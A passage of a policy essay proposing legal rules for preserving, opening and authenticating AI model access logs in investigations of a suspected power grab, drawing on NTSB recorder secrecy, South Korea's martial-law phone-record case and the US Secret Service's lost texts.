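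NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) reports that Scott Manley, an engineer and YouTuber, suggested online that someone could turn the images back into sound. John McElhone, who runs a small turbine company and says he knows nothing about audio, did it with AI tools in about ten minutes. He kept the result to himself, but other people posted theirs. According to KION, the clip covered the last 30 seconds of the flight.

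The NTSB temporarily closed public access to the files of all its investigations, and 41 were still under review at the end of May. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, urged social media companies to remove the clips. The ban on publication applies to the NTSB, not the public, so she could do little else about the people who had posted them.

A custodian could make a similar mistake with an access log. To search text by meaning, software often converts it into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that look meaningless to a person. Researchers have shown that a program can often recover much of the original wording from them. A regulator that published a chart or index made from the sealed text might therefore reveal some of that text. Before any such material is released, someone should try to reconstruct the original text from it, and should repeat the test on older releases as AI improves.

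Punishing people who publish leaked entries would be difficult in the United States. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a public matter, because he had played no part in the recording. It would be easier to punish the person who leaks the log.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Limits like those in aviation could make developers less reluctant to keep full logs. If ordinary litigants couldn't easily get the logs, executives would find it harder to cite legal liability as a reason to avoid monitoring. With clear rules, investigators also wouldn't have to negotiate their terms with the company, as they did after the Hugging Face attack.

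But accident investigators want to learn why an accident happened so they can prevent another. Most of the people they study made honest mistakes, and punishing them would make others hide theirs. Someone who spends eleven nights planning to take over a ministry is acting deliberately, and a more open workplace wouldn't prevent that. Investigators in a case like that need to find out who did it, and a prosecutor has to be able to prove it in court. Under a rule as strict as IFALPA's, nobody could use the best evidence against exec-07, even though it had been preserved.

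Pilots also usually share their passengers' danger, so they want the system to work. Leaders plotting a takeover would want the log to fail, and could use rules made for honest employees to protect themselves. They might describe their sessions as confidential safety research, or insist that the log was only for learning lessons.

Aviation law has separate rules for suspected crimes. In the United States, the FBI takes the lead if the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, finds that an intentional crime may have caused a crash. In the EU, investigators who suspect unlawful interference must tell the competent authorities immediately. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Two days later, a French prosecutor publicly described the voice recording.

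The American procedure would be a poor model for a suspected power grab, because an attorney general loyal to the president could decline to find any sign of a crime. Congressional investigators and prosecutors who don't answer to the president would need to be able to go to a judge themselves.

### A rule for access logs

The FAA's 2001 exception for criminal or deliberate acts is the best starting point, but its wording is too broad for an access log. An employee who deliberately ignores a company policy shouldn't lose all protection, and a government could call almost any leak to a journalist a crime. The law should list the few offences that justify opening the text.

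| Purpose | Who could read the log | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Routine security and safety work | A small team at the developer | The software records every search; managers can't use the results for discipline, except over deliberate security breaches |
| Looking for suspicious patterns | An outside reviewer | Coded metadata only |
| Investigating a listed grave offence | Named investigators | A court order for particular accounts and dates |
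| A lawsuit or criminal defence | The parties and their lawyers | A judge finds the entries necessary for a fair trial and seals them |
| Finding out who spoke to a journalist or regulator | Nobody | None |

The list could include unlawfully seizing control of a government, unlawfully staying in office, and secretly building a loyalty into a model. Destroying the log to hide any of these should count too. The list would also have to cover attempts and serious preparation. The American crime of seditious conspiracy might not cover exec-07's conduct, because it requires at least two people who agree to use force, and exec-07 may have acted alone, using letters of appointment rather than force.

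Investigators would have to give a judge specific grounds for suspecting a listed offence and explain why they couldn't establish the facts without the log. The judge wouldn't need to weigh the effect on employees' candour, because the legislature would already have decided that investigating these offences matters more. Employees could predict the outcome more easily than under Annex 13's test, and a judge sympathetic to a powerful suspect would have less room to protect them.

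The judge could have the selected entries opened privately and release only the relevant ones. If the entries also showed that exec-07 had insulted a colleague or falsified an expense claim, nobody could use that information. Using evidence of another listed offence would require a new order. An accused person should be able to ask for entries from other accounts, which might show that an assistant had the hardware key that night.

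Someone still has to notice a reason to ask for an order. In airlines' flight data programmes, software flags flights that exceed set limits, and at many airlines only a trusted "gatekeeper", often from the pilots' union, can find out who was flying and speak to them. A developer could use a gatekeeper for most of its staff. An engineer with an odd pattern of access may have a good explanation, and a private conversation would settle it. But the same conversation would alert a senior executive, who could then start deleting evidence, so in that case the gatekeeper should take the matter to a judge without telling the company.

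## What do investigators of a suspected power grab need from the custodian?

A warrant is of little use to investigators if the custodian can turn the police away. On 17 December 2024, two weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, police with a warrant for phone records were turned away from the presidential office in Seoul. They waited nearly eight hours and left without the records.

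### The records on the security service's server

Yoon and some of his senior officials used secure phones, which encrypt calls. The Presidential Security Service (PSS) managed the phones and kept call records on its own server. JURIST's *South Korea presidential security service chief resigns* (2025) notes that the PSS guards the president and reports directly to him. The agency that held the records therefore worked for Yoon, the suspect.

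The police wanted to know who had spoken to whom. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, had six secure calls with Yoon on the day of the declaration, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Withdraw After Over 7 Hours Standoff with Presidential Security Service*.

Lawmakers voted against martial law within hours, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. On 6 December, the security service remotely deleted data from the secure phones of Yoon, Seoul police chief Kim Bong-sik, and Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the intelligence service. The same day, Hong told lawmakers that Yoon had ordered him to help round up politicians.

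The National Assembly had already impeached Yoon and suspended his powers when the police came with their warrant, but the service still wouldn't let them search. On 23 December the police wrote to ask the service and the presidential office not to delete the server's records. In January the service sidelined a senior official it suspected of leaking confidential information to the police.

The service became more cooperative after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. Its server automatically deleted records every two days, but police recovered most of them in about three weeks of forensic work, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Secure Encrypted Phone Server Records Related to 'Yoon Arrest Prevention'*. They also found traces of the remote deletions. By 29 May, 163 days after the failed search, they had call records going back to March 2024.

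### What the courts found

In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for former President Yoon, mainly for obstructing his arrest and bypassing members of his cabinet. One count concerned the secure-phone records of Yeo In-hyung, the former head of military counterintelligence, and others. *Appeals court raises Yoon's term to 7 years* (Jung, 2026) describes an order to delete call logs, while *Supreme Court upholds 7-year prison term for ex-President Yoon* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes the offence as restricting access to them. The appeals court treated the fact that nobody had carried out the attempt to restrict access as a mitigating factor, according to *Cabinet Meeting Procedure Flaws and False Press Guidance Also Overturned to Guilty* (The Asia Business Daily).

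Two courts disagreed about the deletions of 6 December. In May 2026 a district court acquitted the security service's former chief, Park Jong-jun, of destroying evidence. The judges accepted that Park's staff had proposed deleting the accounts as a security measure after news media showed the screen of Hong's secure phone, which exposed the ID of Yoon's phone. Financial News' *Former PSS chief Park Jong-jun acquitted in first trial* (2026) adds that Park hadn't gone along with a request from his deputy, Kim Seong-hoon, to delete military commanders' data. Yoon had also told Park to delete data, but Park put him off by saying it would delete itself, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Park Jongjun, Former Presidential Security Chief, Acquitted in First Trial*.

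The Seoul High Court convicted Park on 14 October and sentenced him to a year in prison. The judges found that staff had tested the procedure and that a manager had told Park it would erase data (Lee, 2026, *Former Security Chief Park Jong-jun Gets One Year on Appeal*). They also found that Park had colluded with the head of the intelligence service, who supplied a security pretext by treating Hong as missing. But they accepted that Park had approved the deletions without leading them.

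| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yoon ordered staff to delete or block access to commanders' phone records | Final conviction |
| Park destroyed evidence by approving the deletions of 6 December | Convicted on appeal, after an acquittal |
| Kim Seong-hoon told the server's manager to delete records | An allegation by investigators |
| Yoon led an insurrection | Life sentence in February, now under appeal |

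Nobody could determine Park's intent from the traces on the server alone, so the High Court relied on what the staff had told him beforehand. A custodian should therefore record every request to delete an entry or close an account, along with the reason given, the result of any test and the name of the person who approved the request.

### The Secret Service's missing texts

American investigators had less success with a custodian that wasn't openly resisting them. On 16 January 2021, ten days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol, House committees asked for records from the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Secret Service. On 27 January the Secret Service began moving its phones to new management software. This reset the phones to factory settings, and the agency had left employees to save their own data. Many text messages from 5 and 6 January disappeared.

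The department's inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, asked for records in February. In June his office requested a month of texts from 24 employees, and the agency produced one exchange, in which the chief of the Capitol Police asked for help. In July one of Cuffari's deputies told the department that the office no longer needed the texts, but in December the office asked for them again. Cuffari didn't tell Congress that the texts were lost until July 2022, although his office had reportedly known for more than a year. He then told the Secret Service to stop its own inquiry because he had opened a criminal investigation.

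The Secret Service denied deleting anything maliciously, and it had planned the software change in advance. As far as is publicly known, nobody has recovered the texts. Congress did receive a great many emails and other messages that the agency had stored centrally. The South Korean police also had a central server to examine, which helps explain why they recovered more from a hostile custodian than American investigators did from a careless one.

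### Keeping the log before anyone asks

If the log of the eleven nights had been automatically deleted every two days, it would have held at most the last two nights by the final morning, weeks before anyone became suspicious. The police in Seoul were lucky that forensic tools worked, because deleted data usually survives only until the machine overwrites it.

Japan's National Police Agency (2025) surveyed obstacles to tracing suspects online, and its findings give some idea of how long to keep logs. Police met 687 obstacles in 635 unsolved cases that involved the internet in some way, and 153 of those obstacles were missing logs or similar records. The agency estimated that keeping communication logs for 18 months would remove most of the obstacles caused by missing logs. But most of these cases were hacking and fraud, and someone might spend years preparing a power grab, so 18 months is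 better treated as a minimum.

Investigators also need a copy that the suspect can't reach. The server in Seoul survived, but Yoon's own guards held it for months, and any of them might have obeyed an order to destroy it.

Routine deletion can destroy even a distant copy, so the custodian needs an automatic hold that suspends it. In Seoul the police could only send a letter, and in Washington the committees' request didn't stop the phones from being reset. American law already gives government agencies a stronger tool for communications companies. An agency can, without a judge's approval, require a company to preserve the records it has for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request.

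A custodian of access logs could apply the same rule through software. The software would block deletion if any authorised body asked for a hold or if certain events occurred, such as a declaration of martial law, a missed daily deposit or an attempt to close an account with privileged access. The proposal to delete Hong's account would therefore have triggered a hold on the data. The threshold for a hold can be low because placing one doesn't let anyone read the logs. The custodian shouldn't tell the developer about a hold, because that could alert exec-07.

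### Opening it in hours or in months

Martial law in South Korea lasted about six hours, but the police took almost six months to get the server's records. The records came in time for a trial but far too late to help stop anyone involved.

Suppose a colleague of exec-07 becomes suspicious the morning after the eleventh night. Investigators would need the newest entries first and could leave the earlier legal questions until the trial. The newest entries contain the timetable for the takeover and a ranking of officials by how likely they are to object, so investigators could use them to find out which day the plotters have chosen and warn those officials.

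An emergency procedure could therefore cover only the last few days of one account's records. A duty judge would hear the request by phone or video, and the key holders would need staff on call, since three of the five have to respond. Requests for any other records would go through an ordinary application, which would give lawyers time to contest them.

American wiretap law is more permissive. In some emergencies, including conspiracies that threaten national security, officials can start listening without a judge's approval, provided they apply for it within 48 hours. Allowing the same exception for access logs would be a mistake. The official who declares the emergency may be one of the plotters, trying to find out what investigators could learn, and would already have read the logs by the time a judge refused the application.

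### From an account to a person

The security service in Seoul also kept a ledger of when it issued each secure phone and when it got it back. It first refused to give investigators the ledger, calling it confidential, but handed it to prosecutors by March 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Security Service 'Voluntarily Submits' Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun's Secret Phone Release Ledger* describes the ledger's contents. Without such a ledger, a call record shows which two devices were connected, but people can dispute who was using them. National police chiefs inherited their secure phone from their predecessors, so the same phone could have had different users in different months.

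The equivalent for exec-07 is a register of hardware keys, showing who received each one and when any were reported lost. The custodian should hold a copy from the start. Otherwise, a developer could rewrite the register after the eleven nights to show that the key had been issued to a junior employee.

### Proving the log in court

Chain of custody is the record of everyone who has had a piece of evidence, from its collection until it reaches the courtroom, and of what they did with it. Each person who handles a gun signs for it and reseals the bag, and for a file they can also record its hash. For the question about the minister's signature, the chain might look like this.

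| Event | Who records it | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| The software writes entry 2 | Developer | Time, signature and hash b40a |
| An outside store receives the encrypted entry | Store | Time received and hash of the encrypted file |
| The developer publishes the latest hash | Newspaper and court | Hash 19df and a count of three entries |
| Three holders help to open the entry | Each holder | The court order, the entry number and the time |
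| An examiner reads it | Examiner | The recomputed hash, which should be b40a |

If the examiner gets b40a and can follow the chain from there to 19df, nobody has changed the entry since that morning.

A prosecutor in an American federal court then has to authenticate the log, which means offering enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the prosecutor claims. Since 2017 prosecutors have been able to do this with a written certificate from a qualified person. The certificate can state that a system produces accurate records, or that a copy matches the original, usually because the hashes match. The defence gets notice of the certificate and can dispute it. Gaps in the chain of custody don't necessarily keep evidence out, but the defence can use them to challenge its reliability.

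The records may also be excluded as hearsay, because courts generally don't let anyone use a statement made outside court to prove that what it says is true. Business records are an exception if someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at about the time of the event, and the business made such records as a regular practice. A custodian or another qualified witness can testify to or certify these conditions, but the other side can still argue that the record is untrustworthy.

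Many courts don't treat entries that software generates automatically as hearsay, because no person made the statement. Exec-07's questions would usually be admissible against exec-07 if prosecutors could show that exec-07 typed them. But people would write some of the important records, such as the note explaining the standing exemption, and these would probably need the business records exception. A developer that regularly let executives switch off record-keeping would have trouble showing that keeping such records was its regular practice, and a note written after the investigation began could come too late to qualify.

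The hashes also can't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. An administrator who wanted to frame exec-07 could create false sessions that night, and the store would preserve them. Investigators should compare the log with records that the administrator couldn't have changed.

### Making the custodian obey

The security service argued that secrecy entitled it to refuse searches. In South Korea, investigators generally need the consent of the official in charge to search a place that holds military or official secrets, but the official may refuse only if the search would seriously harm the national interest. The Supreme Court applied this rule in July 2026 to a different warrant, which investigators had used when they tried to arrest Yoon. *Yoon's Seven-Year Sentence Made Final* (Yonhap, 2026) reports that the judges found the security chief's refusal unlawful because he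 hadn't given specific reasons and they saw no risk of serious harm to the national interest.

That ruling came 18 months after the arrest attempts. A law on access logs could remove the need for consent and set a deadline of a few hours, with daily fines for missing it. It could also let a judge send the order to every store and key holder at once. If one store refused to let investigators in, they could get the same entries from another without a standoff. They would still need officers who didn't answer to the suspect in case every store refused.

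### Who may start an inquiry

Yoon's lawyers also argued that the office trying to arrest him, which investigates corruption by senior officials, had no authority over insurrection, and that a sitting president was immune. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It held that immunity prevents prosecution but allows investigation, including collecting and preserving evidence, while the president is in office, according to Choi (2026), in *Yoon's First Conviction Becomes Final 583 Days After Martial Law*.

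Legislators could avoid much of that dispute by specifying in advance who may request which records. Requests that would reveal more should require more evidence.

| Request | Who may make it | Evidence needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend deletion | A prosecutor, inspector general or auditor, or the senior member of either party on an oversight committee | A written reason | Automatic for 90 days, then a judge |
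| Identify the person behind a coded account | A prosecutor, inspector general or oversight committee | Specific facts suggesting a listed offence | A judge |
| Read the questions and answers | An independent prosecutor or a congressional investigation | Probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a listed offence | A judge, then three key holders |

An employee who noticed something odd could go to any of these bodies. It matters that the minority party can suspend deletion, because a president's allies may control the committee. A minority that abused this power could make the custodian keep entries longer, but couldn't read them.

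### When the government invents the plot

A government could also accuse a rival or a company's leaders of planning a coup as a pretext for reading the rival's sessions or getting the company's trade secrets. In 1980 South Korea's military rulers accused the opposition leader Kim Dae-jung of plotting to overthrow the government and used a court-martial to sentence him to death. They spared Kim, who became president in 1998, and a court acquitted him in a retrial in 2004.

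Fabricated computer records helped convict more than 300 Turkish military officers in 2012. The documents supposedly described a 2003 coup plan, but some contained traces of Microsoft Office 2007. In 2015 a court acquitted all 236 defendants in the retrial. If the army had published daily hashes of its files in 2003, the forgers couldn't have passed off new documents as part of that archive.

Requiring investigators to meet a stated threshold of evidence would block the crudest requests, especially if some of the evidence had to come from outside the log. Showing that someone opposed the president or worked late with a powerful model shouldn't be enough to meet it.

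A judge is a weaker safeguard when only the government gets to speak. In 2016 and 2017 the US surveillance court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications, and an FBI lawyer pleaded guilty to altering an email about Page. A lawyer with no ties to the government should therefore argue against each request to open an access log, even if the suspect can't know about the request yet. Courts could assign the judge by lot so officials can't choose a sympathetic one.

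Limiting each order to particular accounts and dates would also stop a government from using one supposed plot to browse everyone else's sessions. In June 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court (2026) ruled that when someone voluntarily hands over a storage device without making clear how much of it may be searched, investigators may take only data related to the suspected offence that led to the handover. Searching or copying the rest is generally unlawful.

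People whose access logs are disclosed to investigators need to be told eventually. Under American wiretap law, a judge must ensure that the people named in an order are notified within 90 days after the surveillance ends, though the judge can postpone this for good cause. The same rule could apply to orders for access logs, with a final deadline that no judge could extend. Exec-07 could then challenge the order, or sue if officials had lied to get it.

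The key holders should log each request, each decision and who read the entries. The courts should add the applications they refused. If four judges had refused an application before a fifth agreed, exec-07's lawyers could ask what officials had told the fifth judge that they hadn't told the others.

Courts also have to remain willing to acquit after investigators open the log. On 26 November, the Supreme Court in Seoul upheld former President Yoon's acquittal on a perjury charge because suspicion couldn't make up for missing proof (The Korea Times, *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case*, 2026). Prosecutors would likewise have to prove whether someone who asked a model how a deputy minister takes office was planning a takeover or writing a novel.
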